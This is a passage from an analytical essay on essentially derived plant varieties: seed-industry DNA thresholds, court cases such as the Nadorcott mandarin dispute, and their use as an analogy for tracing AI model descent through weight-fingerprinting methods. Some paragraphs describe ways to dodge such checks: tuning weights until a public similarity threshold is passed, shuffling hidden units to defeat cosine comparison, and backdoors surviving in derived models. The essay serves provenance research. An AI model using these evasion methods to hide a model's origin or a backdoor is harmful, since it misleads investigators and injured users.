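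Crossing a threshold starts a procedure but does not decide the dispute. In lettuce, the two breeders first try to settle. If they fail, the breeder of the initial variety can ask for ISF arbitration, and the arbitrators may require the other breeder to show that the variety is not an EDV, which can mean opening breeding records to a neutral expert. The accused breeder can reply that the supposed initial variety is itself an EDV of an older variety. If the similarity between those two exceeds the threshold, the burden of proof moves to the claimant. These arbitration rules bind only parties that have agreed to them.

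Ryegrass breeders phased in their threshold. According to UPOV, companies that adopted the code could make no claims over EDVs first sold or registered in its first two years. If an EDV was first sold or registered in the next three years, they had to license it at half the normal royalty.

The two maize thresholds create three zones. ISF's *Identification of SNP Markers to Aid Assessment of Essential Derivation in Maize* (2014) gives them for SNPs as follows:

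- Green, below 91 per cent: no essential derivation.
- Orange, from 91 per cent to just below 95 per cent: a potential EDV, whose breeder has to disprove derivation.
- Red, 95 per cent or above: a strong indication of an EDV.

The description of the green zone is too strong. ISF's general position, adopted in 2003, was only that a score below the threshold creates no presumption of derivation. In the red zone, even a very high score supports only a finding of predominant derivation, which is one of several conditions in the definition of an EDV.

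The maize procedure also became harsher on the accused breeder between the two versions. Under the 2007 guideline, a score of 82 per cent prompted an examination of other evidence, such as the plants' characteristics and breeding records, and the burden of proof shifted only if the evidence as a whole was strong enough. Under ISF (2014), the burden shifts as soon as the score exceeds the threshold, and the other evidence is considered afterwards.

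The rise from 82 to 91 per cent did not make the test more lenient, because SNPs generally gave smaller distances than the earlier markers when ISF's experts scored 58 inbred lines and 34 pairs of closely related lines with both. The journal article *Study on Essential Derivation in Maize* (Rousselle, Jones and colleagues, 2015) later described how the SNPs were selected.

Chance matches explain the difference, because two unrelated lines will agree half the time at a SNP with two equally common variants but only a fifth of the time at an SSR with five. By the equation above, a line backcrossed twice would then match its recurrent parent at about 94 per cent of SNPs and 90 per cent of SSRs. The conversion carried the old thresholds over to the new markers, so it provides no evidence that 82 per cent was the right choice. ISF described the error rate as low in both guidelines without giving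 a figure.

### SNP studies of maize and rice

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Parameters for Defining “Essentially Derived Varieties” of Maize Inbred Lines*, analysed 28 seed-bank samples of 21 well-known Chinese inbreds with a chip that reads 56,000 SNPs. Three lines that they classed as the products of one, two and three backcrosses had about 80, 89 and 96 per cent of the recurrent parent's genome. These figures are close to the theoretical averages, but they inferred the number of backcrosses partly from the same data, so the agreement is not an independent check.

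These percentages leave out the markers at which the two parents agree, so they are also not directly comparable with ISF's zones. If the parents in each case matched at half of all SNPs, the three lines would score about 90, 94 and 98 per cent, which would put one line in each zone.

DNA evidence can correct a breeding record. Breeders had recorded the line JiV057 as a mutant of line 444, but Yan and colleagues found that 15 per cent of JiV057's genome came from an unidentified source. That is far too much for a mutation, so JiV057 probably had a second parent.

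Yan and colleagues also compared pairs of samples that were supposed to be the same line. Three pairs differed at fewer than 0.5 per cent of SNPs, but the other three differed at 6.0, 6.2 and 13.2 per cent. The last pair was only 86.8 per cent similar. ISF's thresholds apply to a different set of SNPs, but they would put this line in the green zone when compared with itself. Yan and colleagues suspected that the differences came from mutations, stray pollen and leftover genetic variation within the lines, and recommended checking the purity of the seed before any test for derivation.

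*Effective identification of varieties by nucleotide polymorphisms* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a small, cheap set of markers could replace a large one in rice. The study treated two varieties as having a derived relationship if they matched at 97.5 per cent or more of about 404,000 SNPs. Using 3,024 varieties, it then selected a set of 390 SNPs that gave nearly the same answers with a threshold of 98.5 per cent.

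Yuan and colleagues then tried the small set of SNPs on 1,568 other varieties. The large set had flagged 263 of these as derived. The small set flagged 129, of which 108 (84 per cent) were among the 263. It therefore found only 41 per cent of the varieties that the large set had flagged. It did far better on a further 401 varieties, but most of these were easy cases because they had the same names as varieties already used in the search. In all these tests, a finding counted as correct if the larger set gave the same answer. They did not check the results against pedigrees, so the figures measure how closely two similarity tests agree and don't show how often either detects real derivation.

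### Narrow gene pools

A narrow gene pool, like convergent breeding, can make independently bred varieties look derived, as with crisphead lettuce. Only 5 per cent of crisphead pairs had a similarity score above 0.98, so the rule used for butterheads would have set the threshold there, but the study group kept it at 0.96. The group argued that crisphead breeders should have to match the diversity found among butterheads, and that the breeding history of many crisphead pairs above 0.96 suggested derivation.

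The argument from breeding history is stronger. Requiring crispheads to be as varied as butterheads is a policy for encouraging diversity, and it exposes breeders to claims because of the type of lettuce they breed. Breeding histories are evidence only for the pairs of varieties they cover, and a breeder whose lettuce resembles another by coincidence still has to prove that the resemblance is coincidental.

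ISF says such a breeder can do so by producing the records. Its arbitration rules make this easier by letting a party show confidential records to the tribunal but not to the competitor. This works for a breeder who kept good records, but it would help less with an old variety whose records have disappeared.

Maize breeders have a more general complaint, since they often make new inbreds by crossing a few elite lines. Yan and colleagues cite a proposal to raise the threshold for dependency to at least 90 per cent and limit the initial breeder's claim to five years. They consider the reasoning at least partly sound, because excessive claims by the owners of the initial lines could obstruct maize breeding.

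### Disagreement between laboratories and markers

Two laboratories can get different scores from the same plants. According to Heckenberger, laboratories reading the same SSR fragment have differed by up to two DNA letters, which is enough to make one variant look like another if the repeated unit is two letters long. When sugar beet researchers repeated every step of an AFLP analysis, 97.6 per cent of the bands matched, although other groups reported figures close to 100 per cent. At 97.6 per cent, two tests of the same lettuce would give a Jaccard score of roughly 0.976, more than halfway from a perfect match to the threshold.

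The choice of markers adds further uncertainty. ISF's lettuce protocol uses ten sets of AFLP markers and has a margin of error of about 0.014 either way, so a pair that scores 0.965 could really be below 0.96. According to a UPOV paper, American maize breeders chose a core panel of 150 SSRs and French breeders chose one of 163. SNP scores are much more stable. ISF reported a standard deviation of 0.004 for its 3,072 SNPs, compared with 0.031 for the French SSR panel. The orange zone is therefore about ten standard deviations wide on SNPs and fewer than three on the French panel.

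ISF tries to resolve the remaining disagreement by fixing the procedure in advance. The lettuce protocol specifies the markers and the formula, and requires laboratories to use seed from the sample or batch that the breeder gave the authorities when applying for protection. Any new type of marker must rank pairs of varieties in nearly the same order as the old one. For maize, ISF advises keeping a set of reference lines in long-term storage so that later methods can be calibrated against them. A tribunal can also send both varieties to an independent laboratory. Where these rules apply, they deal with most of the objection. But many crops have no agreed protocol, and the parties can then present rival measurements, as they did in a dispute over the cut flower Gypsophila.

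### Breeding to stay below the threshold

Once a threshold is public, a breeder can check new lines against it before anyone else does. At UPOV's 2019 seminar, Magali Pla of the French seed company Limagrain described how the company does this in maize. It uses the public SNP set to measure the distance between the parents of a planned cross, to avoid crosses that are too narrow. It then measures the distance between the offspring and their parents and discards potential EDVs early. It also never crosses two sister lines from the same commercial hybrid. Krieger and colleagues report that breeders also use the maize zones to avoid working too close to a competitor's material.

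Supporters of thresholds can reasonably regard this as success, since the EDV rule was meant to make breeders keep new varieties genetically distant from existing ones. Pla argued that the rule also increases the diversity of varieties on the market. A breeder who knows the threshold can invest in a new line with less fear of a lawsuit.

A breeder could take most of what is valuable in a competitor's line and add just enough unrelated DNA to score 90 per cent. Lines from the same backcross vary, so the breeder could produce many, test them all, and keep a productive one that happens to fall in the green zone. Using more markers would not prevent this, because the line would still differ at 10 per cent of them. The score gives every marker equal weight, whether it lies near a gene for yield or in a stretch of DNA with no known effect.

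Pla's account comes from a company explaining how it complies, so it does not show whether anyone does this. The best protection is to treat the threshold as one piece of evidence, so that the owner of the initial variety can still rely on breeding records or the plants' characteristics when the score is low. ISF's summary of the maize rules weakens that protection by calling the green zone free of essential derivation.

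The developer of a derived AI model could exploit a published threshold much more quickly than a maize breeder could. A breeder has to grow another generation to get new lines, and can only choose among the combinations that appear. A developer can recalculate a similarity score after every change to the weights and keep adjusting them until the score falls below the threshold, while checking that the model still works. A threshold that correctly sorts models whose developers weren't hiding anything may therefore fail when a developer is trying to disguise a derived model.

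## How courts have judged derivation between plants

In the English mandarin case, the High Court of Justice recorded as undisputed that courts had applied the definition of an essentially derived variety only a handful of times worldwide and never in the UK. In the rulings that exist, DNA scores have counted for less than the seed industry's thresholds would suggest. Judges have relied more on breeding histories and on how the plants differ.

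### The Dutch flower cases

Overdijk (2013), in *Essentially Derived Varieties*, summarised three Dutch cases for a UPOV seminar. One concerns freesias. The other two concern Gypsophila, a cut flower with sprays of tiny blooms. The Israeli breeder Danziger, which owns the protected Gypsophila variety Million Stars, was the claimant in both. The table gives the evidence in each case. The characteristics it refers to are those that official examiners check when testing whether a new variety is distinct, uniform and stable.

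| Older and newer variety | Claimant's AFLP result | Defendant's AFLP result | Characteristics that differed | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricastor and Mercurius (freesia) | No difference | None listed | 1 of 39 | Infringement (interim, 2008) |
| Million Stars and Bambino | 0.91 Jaccard | More than 13% difference, produced later | At least 9, according to the defendant | Infringement (interim, 2007) |
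| Million Stars and Blancanieves | 0.944 and 0.937 Jaccard | 0.822 Jaccard | 17 of 21 | Not an EDV (appeal, 2009) |

The freesia case was easy because the only listed difference was a slightly rougher stem. The flowers also differed in size, but size was not on the list. The judge ordered the company Hofland to stop marketing the freesia Mercurius. The DNA result did not show whether Mercurius was a mutant or a relabelled copy, but the claimant could win either way.

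In the Bambino case, Danziger suggested that somebody had produced Bambino by irradiating Million Stars. The defendant, Biological Industries, denied using Million Stars, but the judge did not believe it. According to IE-Forum's *Danziger Dan Flower Farm vs. Biological Industries Plant Propagation Ltd. c.s* (2007), the judge was partly persuaded because Bambino and Million Stars resembled each other far more than other Gypsophila varieties that were not mutants did. This was the best of the judge's reasons, because it compared the pair's similarity score with those of unrelated pairs from the same crop.

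The judge's other reasons were weaker. An expert had said that irradiation might change about 3.5 per cent of the markers, or 8 out of 228, but a Jaccard score of 0.91 means about 9 per cent of the bands did not match. The judge also pointed to thresholds below 0.90 in other crops, which Overdijk gives as 0.82 for cotton and 0.875 for maize. These look like the seed federation's figures with the crops swapped, and neither was a Jaccard score on AFLPs. The judge dismissed the visible differences between the plants because they were not part of the official test, although Biological Industries maintained that at least nine of them were on UPOV's list.

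Danziger lost its case over Blancanieves, even though its similarity scores were higher than those for Bambino. This time it argued that somebody had doubled the chromosomes of Million Stars to produce Blancanieves. The seller, Astée Flowers, commissioned its own AFLP test, which found a much lower similarity. If each laboratory had scored 250 bands, about 45 would have failed to match in Astée's test, compared with 14 in Danziger's best result.

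The Court of Appeal in The Hague gave the final ruling on 29 December 2009. It considered the use of AFLP markers "open to objections". It held that a reliable comparison needed markers that each have many variants, taken from a representative sample of the whole genome, and that the 230 to 260 markers in evidence were too few. This criticism applied to both sides' tests, but it hurt Danziger more because Danziger was trying to prove derivation.

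The court also held that an EDV may differ from its initial variety in only one or a few inherited characteristics. Examiners had found 17 differences between Blancanieves and Million Stars. Nine concerned the plant's architecture and the form of its flowers, which matter to growers and sellers of cut flowers. Nine was more than a few, so Blancanieves was not an EDV.

Counting the characteristics that differ works badly for the kind of derivation Danziger alleged, because doubling a plant's chromosomes is a single act that can alter many traits. If Danziger was right about the origin of Blancanieves, a competitor benefited under the rule from choosing a technique with large side effects. UPOV's 2023 guidance no longer limits the differences to one or a few, so a court that followed it might decide the same facts differently.

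Danziger and Astée's dispute also had a counterpart in Israel. A presentation by the law firm Seligsohn Gabrieli & Co. (2013) used the same two flowers to illustrate how the burden of proof can shift. It labelled Blancanieves the "Defendant's EDV", the opposite of what the court in The Hague had decided, though this was the firm's label and not a court's judgment. According to *The development of the CJEU case law in plant variety rights* (Manno, 2021), courts in different countries have often reached diverging decisions on EDVs, which is a reason UPOV was rewriting its guidance.

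### The mandarin case

In the early 1980s a Moroccan researcher, El Bachir Nadori, picked out a promising mandarin tree, a cross between the variety Murcott and an unknown pollinator. Farmers tried it, found too many seeds in the fruit, and removed their trees in 1985. The same year Nadori sent budwood, the shoots that nurseries graft, to the University of California at Riverside. In 1988 he noticed that flowers that opened out of season gave seedless fruit. He then covered some trees with insect nets before they flowered, and they also bore seedless fruit, while uncovered trees still bore seedy fruit. The variety, now called Nadorcott, became a commercial success.

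Riverside meanwhile irradiated budwood descended from Nadori's shipment in order to make the trees sterile. The result was Tang Gold, also sold as Tango. Nador Cott Protection (NCP), which owns the rights in Nadorcott, sued Asda and its import business for selling Tang Gold mandarins in Britain.

Nadorcott and Tang Gold can both set fruit without fertilisation, and neither can fertilise itself, so an isolated tree of either variety bears seedless fruit. When other mandarins grow nearby, bees can bring compatible pollen to Nadorcott, and growers in South Africa have counted up to 24 seeds in one fruit. Nadorcott's pollen can also cause seeds in a neighbour's crop. Tang Gold's pollen and ovules don't function, so it doesn't form seeds or cause them in other trees. The parties agreed that the varieties differed only in whether they had viable pollen and whether they produced seeds after cross-pollination.

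The court did not need to consider genetic distance, because Asda accepted that Tang Gold came from Nadorcott and that irradiation had caused both differences. The parent's identity had earlier looked less certain, because the tree was still called W Murcott when Nadori sent the budwood to California. If W Murcott had been a separate, older variety, Tang Gold would have descended from a plant that NCP did not own. According to FreshPlaza's *Asda could not argue that W. Murcott and Nadorcott are distinct*, Mr Justice Mellor ruled at a preliminary hearing that Asda could not make that argument.

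NCP's best argument was that Nadorcott and Tang Gold are the same fruit by the time they reach the shops. Commercial growers never let Nadorcott cross-pollinate, so shoppers get seedless mandarins from both varieties, with the same size, skin and ease of peeling. NCP quoted a Riverside professor who had worked on Tang Gold and compared it to a car with every detail of last year's model, but "one that gets 10 miles more per gallon". On this view, irradiation had made Nadorcott cheaper to grow, and everything that made people buy the fruit still came from the original.

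Mellor accepted that commercial Nadorcott trees are in practice always grown in conditions that keep the fruit seedless, but he considered the position of the growers who have to create those conditions. Asda's expert, Rodrigo Latado, explained that they must cover the trees with nets or plant them two or three kilometres from compatible varieties, which can mean leaving part of a farm unused or running an isolated orchard at extra cost. If a neighbour plants the wrong variety, the fruit will contain seeds and sell for less. In some countries, growers whose pollen spoils a neighbour's crop risk prosecution. Tang Gold's growers have none of these problems. Mellor therefore found that seediness and pollen viability were essential characteristics of Nadorcott, and that Tang Gold had retained neither. The claim failed on 12 March 2026 for that reason, although nobody disputed that Tang Gold was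 descended from Nadorcott.

Farmers once rejected the tree because of its seeds, which supports the judge's finding about them. But it is strange to call seediness essential, since UPOV's guidance ties that term to a variety's value and seeds make a mandarin worth less. In effect, the judge treated a weakness as essential because growers spend so much to avoid it. A breeder can then escape the original breeder's claim by curing a serious defect in a protected variety, but not a trivial one. Supporters of a narrow rule will see that as a fair reward for a real improvement. NCP told Fruitnet, in *Group to fight on after court ruled Asda had not infringed plant*, that such a narrow reading discourages investment in new plants.

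NCP also made the finding easier to reach. It never set out which characteristics of Nadorcott it considered essential, and it did not answer Asda's written claim that these two were. Its barrister argued at trial that seediness was not essential, but the judge thought the argument lacked real conviction. The two sides had agreed not to cross-examine each other's experts, which kept the trial to two days and left Latado's account of growers' costs untested. A future claimant would probably contest the finding much harder, so the ruling is firmer on the meaning of the statute than on the facts about mandarins.

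The judge gave no weight to Riverside's spending on developing Tang Gold, which Asda had offered as evidence of genuine breeding, because he had nothing to compare it with. He also found both sides' policy arguments too general to help. He remarked that the concept is a "narrow extension" of the breeder's right, and that the EU's different wording might lead to a different result.

His own findings suggest that it would. He held that Tang Gold conforms to Nadorcott in its essential characteristics, apart from the differences caused by irradiation. The EU regulation has no separate requirement that the variety retain those characteristics, so a court applying it to the same findings would have little reason to reject the claim. The Spanish court hearing NCP's case against Tang Gold's licence holder will have to apply the regulation's wording.

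NCP obtained permission to appeal on 15 April 2026, according to *Sowing the Seeds* (Edwards, Conlan and colleagues, 2026). Asda has separately asked the UK's plant variety office to cancel the Nadorcott right. The grounds are lack of novelty, distinctness and entitlement, according to *'Tang Gold' is not essentially derived from 'Nadorcott' plant variety* (Bosse, 2026).

The mandarin ruling would mislead anyone tracing a fault in an AI model who took "not essentially derived" to mean "unrelated". Tang Gold matches Nadorcott in every tested characteristic but two. If Nadorcott had an undiscovered weakness to some disease, Tang Gold would very probably have it too. Similarly, a developer might remove the behaviour a base model is best known for, changing its character in users' eyes, but leave a backdoor intact. Judges in plant cases consider the variety as a whole because they are deciding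 whether its breeder deserves a share of the sales. An investigator tracing a backdoor needs to know whether that one behaviour was inherited, however much else has changed.

### Growers first, then sellers

Asda had neither bred nor grown Tang Gold, so it had a second defence. A breeder's right mainly covers propagating material, such as seeds, cuttings and budwood. It extends to harvested material, such as fruit, only if the fruit came from unauthorised use of propagating material. Even then, breeders have no claim over the fruit if they had a "reasonable opportunity" to exercise their right against that earlier use.

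Under what lawyers call the cascade principle, breeders are meant to pursue the nurseries and growers who multiply the plant first, and to turn to the people who sell the crop only if that fails. Japan proposed the principle at the 1991 conference, where its delegate warned that trade would become very uncertain if breeders could choose the stage at which to make their claims. Sweden's delegate agreed that breeders should not be free to choose where in the chain to collect royalties.

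Asda argued that NCP had already had the opportunity to enforce its rights upstream. More than 80 per cent of Asda's Tang Gold came from Spain and South Africa, where NCP owned rights, had known about the trees for years and had gone to court. In Asda's view, a breeder could sue the nurseries or the retailers, but not both. A breeder who won against the nurseries would get compensation and stop the supply, while one who lost would have no claim against anybody. Asda said that allowing both kinds of lawsuit at once would duplicate work, risk contradictory judgments and be unfair to retailers who had bought the fruit in good faith.

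Mellor rejected most of this, although he had already dismissed NCP's claim and was dealing with the point only in case of an appeal. He held that only an opportunity to exercise the *British* right counts, and NCP could not have used that right against orchards abroad. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reasoned the same way about a broom heather called Melanie, which a French producer grew and a defendant sold in Germany. Mellor also held that exercising a right means enforcing it, so that nobody obtains the fruit, and that filing a lawsuit is not enough. Even if the Spanish and South African rights had counted, NCP had not yet managed to enforce them.

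Bosse attributes to the judge, Mellor, the stronger statement that no court could consider it reasonable to wait one or two decades for a trial. Those words come from Mellor's summary of NCP's argument. Mellor himself said only that the test is flexible and depends on all the circumstances.

Asda did better on fruit from Peru, Chile and Egypt, where NCP owns no rights. Mellor held that use of a plant can be unauthorised only where somebody has the power to authorise it, so NCP could not have enforced its rights against those mandarins even if Tang Gold had been an EDV. This result is awkward because, as Manno explains, the treaty extended protection to harvested material precisely to stop imports of fruit and cut flowers from countries without plant variety rights. On Mellor's reading, a producer could avoid a British right by moving the orchard to one of those countries.

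The judgment also seems inconsistent on this point. In one paragraph, Mellor reasoned that only unauthorised use in Britain would be relevant, because the statute is concerned only with British rights. Taken literally, that would exclude the Spanish and South African fruit too, and leave breeders with no claim over any imported crop. Yet he concluded that NCP would have been entitled to an injunction and to money for past sales if Tang Gold had been an EDV. The appeal judges may have to choose between these positions if they disagree with him about derivation.

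The parties also disagreed about who had to prove whether there had been a reasonable opportunity. Mellor had enough evidence to decide the case without settling this, but he was inclined to think that the burden falls on whoever raises the point, in this case Asda. He accepted NCP's practical argument that a seller knows or can find out where its fruit comes from, while the owner of a plant right may be unable to find every orchard that supplies the seller.

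Before suing, NCP asked Asda for the names of its growers. Asda refused, and later produced contracts with the names blacked out. NCP called it extraordinary that Asda could conceal who the growers were while saying NCP had had a fair chance to sue them. Eurosemillas, the Spanish company that holds the master licence for Tang Gold, had an agreement with South African growers under which they were to graft the variety preferably in the middle of a field, so as to be "as invisible as possible for occasional visitors", and to mark the trees with a code instead of the variety's name.

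In a second German case, a merchant bought cereal from farmers between 2013 and 2018, and the owners of the variety found out only when they inspected the merchant's suppliers in 2019. The Federal Court of Justice held that the legal power to sue the farmers did not count as an opportunity to act. The owners needed a real chance to act against the specific planting that produced the grain, which they could not have had before they knew about that planting.

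Someone harmed by an AI product is often in NCP's position, able to see what the product does but not which models went into it. The same reasoning would put the burden of explaining the product's origins on the company that sells it. The comparison is weaker further up the supply chain, because a supermarket can trace a mandarin to an orchard by asking its suppliers, while a company that downloaded a model may know only what the uploader wrote on the model's page. The cascade exists to decide where a breeder collects royalties, so it gives no reason to make an injured customer pursue the original developer first.

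### An apple mutant and two American parentage cases

The Western Australian Agriculture Authority owns the rights in Cripps Pink, the apple sold as Pink Lady. Teak Enterprises owns the rights in Barnsby, a mutation of Cripps Pink. According to Bosse (2025), in *General Court decision doesn't fall far from the Board of Appeal's tree*, the authority had Barnsby declared essentially derived in 2020, so Teak cannot market it without permission.

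Teak has also asked the EU's plant variety office to cancel the European rights in the parent variety, Cripps Pink, and in a sister variety, Cripps Red, arguing that growers in Australon had been able to buy the trees too long before the authority applied for protection. The office refused in 2021 to open proceedings. Its Board of Appeal overruled it in 2024, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court confirmed that the office must examine the claim. If the office cancels the right in Cripps Pink, Teak will be free to sell Barnsby in the EU without having disputed its ancestry.

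In the United States, plant breeders have proved parentage without relying on the EDV rule. In *Pioneer Hi-Bred v Holden Foundation Seeds*, Pioneer accused its rival Holden of breeding maize lines from Pioneer's secret inbred lines. Holden replied that they came from its own line, L120. The trial court heard evidence from two laboratory tests on the plants' proteins and from trials in which experts grew the lines side by side, and it did not believe Holden's account. In 1994 the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld damages of about $46.7 million.

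Pioneer sued for theft of a trade secret, so it had to show that Holden's lines came from Pioneer's, but it did not have to establish which characteristics were essential. As in the Bambino case, the laboratory results were most damaging when combined with a breeding history that the judge found implausible. Neither defendant could rely on coincidence once the court had rejected its explanation of where the plants came from.

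In 2017 a federal jury in San Francisco found against two former University of California strawberry breeders and the company they had founded, which had used the university's varieties in its breeding programme without permission. The university relied on its patents and on the duties the breeders had owed it as employees. American patent law has no equivalent of the breeder's exemption, so using the plants as parents could itself be unlawful. Under a UPOV breeder's right, the company would not have needed permission to make the crosses, and the university would have had to show that the new strawberries were EDVs, which the offspring of an ordinary cross usually are not.

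### Why so few cases reach judgment

NCP's other litigation shows how long these disputes can take. It sued Eurosemillas and a Valencian research institute in Spain on 3 April 2008. The court refused an interim order that July. The agriculture ministry then disputed whether a court could decide EDV status, and Spain's Supreme Court did not confirm that it could until December 2011. In 2012 the court suspended the case again so that NCP could file an administrative complaint with the institute it was suing. In 2016 Eurosemillas asked the EU's plant variety office to cancel the Nadorcott right, and that challenge went through four levels before it finally failed in March 2025. At the time of the English trial in November 2025, the Spanish case still had no trial date.

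The South African case was little faster. NCP's licensee there heard rumours that nurseries were selling Tang Gold, and in July 2014 its manager found tens of thousands of young trees at one of them, labelled only as mandarins. Records from the industry's budwood supplier showed that nurseries had received 121,810 Tang Gold buds in the 2012–13 season and 417,708 the following season. NCP sued in October 2014. Eleven years later the parties were still exchanging documents, mostly about whether NCP's right was valid. Because an orchard produces fruit for decades, each year of delay gave the other side another harvest.

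Both NCP and the owner of Cripps Pink have also had to defend the right on which their EDV claims rested. A breeder who sues over one mutant may lose control of the original variety and the royalties that growers already pay on it. Breeders therefore have good reason to sue only over a mutant that threatens a large part of their business.

Many disputes also end without a judge's ruling. Fruitnet's *UK judge's decision to dismiss Nador Cott Protection's case could mean retailers* reports that NCP sued Sainsbury's over Tang Gold in January 2024 and that, according to NCP, the supermarket had agreed by the end of the year to stop selling it until other proceedings were decided. In Australia, Manno notes, the office that grants breeders' rights can itself decide whether a variety is an EDV, in proceedings similar to a trade mark opposition. Seed companies can use their federation's arbitration,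 which produces no public precedent. The published rulings are therefore a skewed sample. A company caught with a near-identical mutant has good reason to settle, and the disputes that reach a final judgment tend to be those in which each side had a plausible case.

Because there are few rulings, breeders and their associations have had to work out among themselves what the treaty means. Bosse observes that a judge who reads the text closely may find no basis for their settled assumptions. For example, UPOV's guidance had encouraged the belief that a mutant of a protected variety is always an EDV, but the first British judge to consider the question disagreed.

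## Comparing the weights of two models

Two unrelated maize lines can match at half of their DNA markers, partly because all maize has common ancestors. Two language models, however, may have no common ancestor. If they started from different random weights, their final weights are almost uncorrelated, even if they share a design and learned from the same text. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to those of its base model. Anyone who has both models' weights can therefore test for descent by measuring how closely the weights agree.

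### Cosine similarity

The simplest measure treats each model's weights as one long list. For two lists *a* and *b*:

*cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))*

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. For example, if a base model has only three weights, 2, −1 and 3, a fine-tune with weights of 2.1, −1 and 2.9 scores 0.999 against it, while a separate model with weights of −1, 3 and 2 scores 0.07. Short lists can agree by chance, but this becomes less likely as the lists grow. For *n* random weights, a typical chance score is about 1/√*n*, or roughly 0.00001 for a model with 7 billion weights.

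*HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared Meta's LLaMA-7B with ten models that other developers had made from it. All ten scored between 0.996 and 0.9998, including two whose developers had continued pretraining on 20 gigabytes of text to teach the model Chinese. Four separately trained models of the same size and design, including Meta's own LLaMA-2, scored between 0.010 and 0.015. Even these low scores are far above 0.00001, so training gives unrelated models a little in common.

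To test whether a fine-tuned model could move further from the original and still work, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with a penalty for similarity to its original weights. When the similarity had fallen to 0.97, the model's average score on standard tests had dropped from 62.5 to 40.3 per cent. At 0.87 it was 33.4 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Pushing the weights away by this method ruins the model, but other methods might still produce a working descendant with less similar weights.

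Long further training can change the weights substantially. Llemma, a mathematical model, descends from Llama 2 through a programming model called CodeLlama. The training that turned Llama 2 into CodeLlama and then into Llemma used about 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the amount Meta had used for Llama 2. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, measured a cosine similarity of only 0.51 between Llemma and Llama 2, but this is still more than 30 times the highest score among the four unrelated models.

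### Why the order of the weights matters

A language model passes text through a stack of layers (32 in many models with 7 billion weights). Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. The feed-forward part contains thousands of hidden units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by one set of weights, adds the products, applies a simple function *f* to the sum, and multiplies the result by another set of weights. The layer then adds up the units' outputs, so the order of the units doesn't affect the result.

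Suppose a layer has one input *x* and two hidden units, and computes 3*f*(2*x*) + 5*f*(7*x*). Its incoming weights are (2, 7) and its outgoing weights are (3, 5). Swapping the units changes these lists to (7, 2) and (5, 3) but leaves the sum the same. Cosine similarity compares the lists position by position, so the score between the two versions is only 0.67. With thousands of units, the score can fall almost to zero. Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units in fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5. This lowered the cosine similarity between each fine-tune and its base by 0.93 to 0.99, although the shuffled models still computed the same thing.

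Reordering can also happen innocently. A widely used program for converting models to the GGUF file format rearranges part of the attention weights in Llama-type models. Bin Adil and Aamir reverse this rearrangement before comparing files. A converted copy of Mistral-7B, with its weights also rounded to about 4 bits each, then scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

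Multiplying the outgoing weights by the incoming ones and adding the products avoids the problem, because the order of the units doesn't affect the sum. In the two-unit example, 3 × 2 + 5 × 7 and 5 × 7 + 3 × 2 both equal 41. In a real layer, the same operation combines two large grids of weights into one, in which every entry is a sum over all the hidden units. The result also stays the same if somebody doubles a unit's incoming weights and halves its outgoing ones. Pairs of attention grids can be multiplied in a similar way, and Zeng and colleagues built their main fingerprint from products of this kind. The ten LLaMA-7B descendants scored at least 0.91 on it, and the four unrelated models scored at most 0.03.

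### Comparing the spread of attention weights

Other methods reduce each layer to a few numbers. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) takes the four grids of attention weights in every layer and calculates the standard deviation of each, which measures how widely its weights spread around their average. A model with 32 layers gives a curve of 32 points for each grid. The method normalises the curves and measures how closely two models' curves correlate. If one model has more layers, the method stretches the other's curves by interpolation. Reordering the weights within a grid has no effect, because the standard deviation doesn't depend on their order.

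Separately trained models can have curves of much the same shape, which weakens this method. Bin Adil and Aamir, who use it as one of their signals, cite a range of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs and above 0.9 for derived ones. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested 27 pairs drawn from eight independently trained models. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7 and six of those scored above 0.9, with the highest, Llama 2 against a model from DeepSeek, reaching 0.956. A score of 0.92, which would look like strong evidence of derivation under the older baseline, would be unremarkable given these results. The difference matters because critics used this measure against Huawei's Pangu model.

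All 20 pairs that shared a base model scored at least 0.997, so a much higher threshold of 0.99 would have separated them from the 27 independent pairs.

Chen and colleagues proposed a replacement called Trace. It gave the independent pairs an average of 0.31 and a maximum of 0.62, and again gave every pair with a shared base at least 0.997. Trace, which they describe as a measure of "spectral energy", is the square root of the sum of a grid's squared weights. If the weights average about zero, that is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant. The improvement therefore probably comes from including the feed-forward grids as well as the attention ones, or from the way Trace combines the separate correlations.

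Their evidence is also more limited than it looks. They report more than 110 pairs, but only 57 are distinct, because they made half of the pairs by adding slight random noise to the models in the other half. The noise was supposed to be too small to affect how the models worked, but it sometimes had a large effect on the results. Trace for two sizes of Google's Gemma model fell from 0.62 to 0.03, while the values for pairs with a shared base hardly changed.

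### Singular values

A grid of weights turns one list of numbers into another, and it stretches some lists more than others. Its singular values are the stretching factors in its main directions. Fine-tuning tends to change only the small ones, so the large ones can serve as a fingerprint of the original model.

Wang and colleagues multiply pairs of attention grids, as described above, and compare the largest singular values of the products layer by layer. If the models have different numbers of layers, their program searches for the best alignment between the layers, with a penalty for each one it skips. They used this method to match Llama 2 with Sheared-LLaMA, a pruned descendant with 1.3 billion weights, at a score of 0.89. The plain cosine measure gave zero for the same pair because the grids no longer had matching shapes.

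Two versions of the method had F1 scores of 0.987 and 0.973 on 55 related and unrelated pairs built around Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. F1 combines missed matches and false ones into a single figure, and with 55 pairs these scores correspond to one and two mistakes. But each version's threshold was chosen to give the best result on those same pairs, so both versions might do worse on new ones. On the more accurate version, Meta's older OPT-6.7B scored 0.50 against Llama 2 although the two are unrelated, while Qwen2.5-7B, also unrelated, scored zero.

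Chen and colleagues also measured how far the main directions had rotated, which gives some idea of how much a descendant has changed. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on increasing shares of a set of 52,000 instructions, the alignment score fell from 0.976 with a tenth of the set to 0.889 with all of it. But a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had been rounded to 4 bits, with no new training, scored 0.357, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has had a lot of new training.

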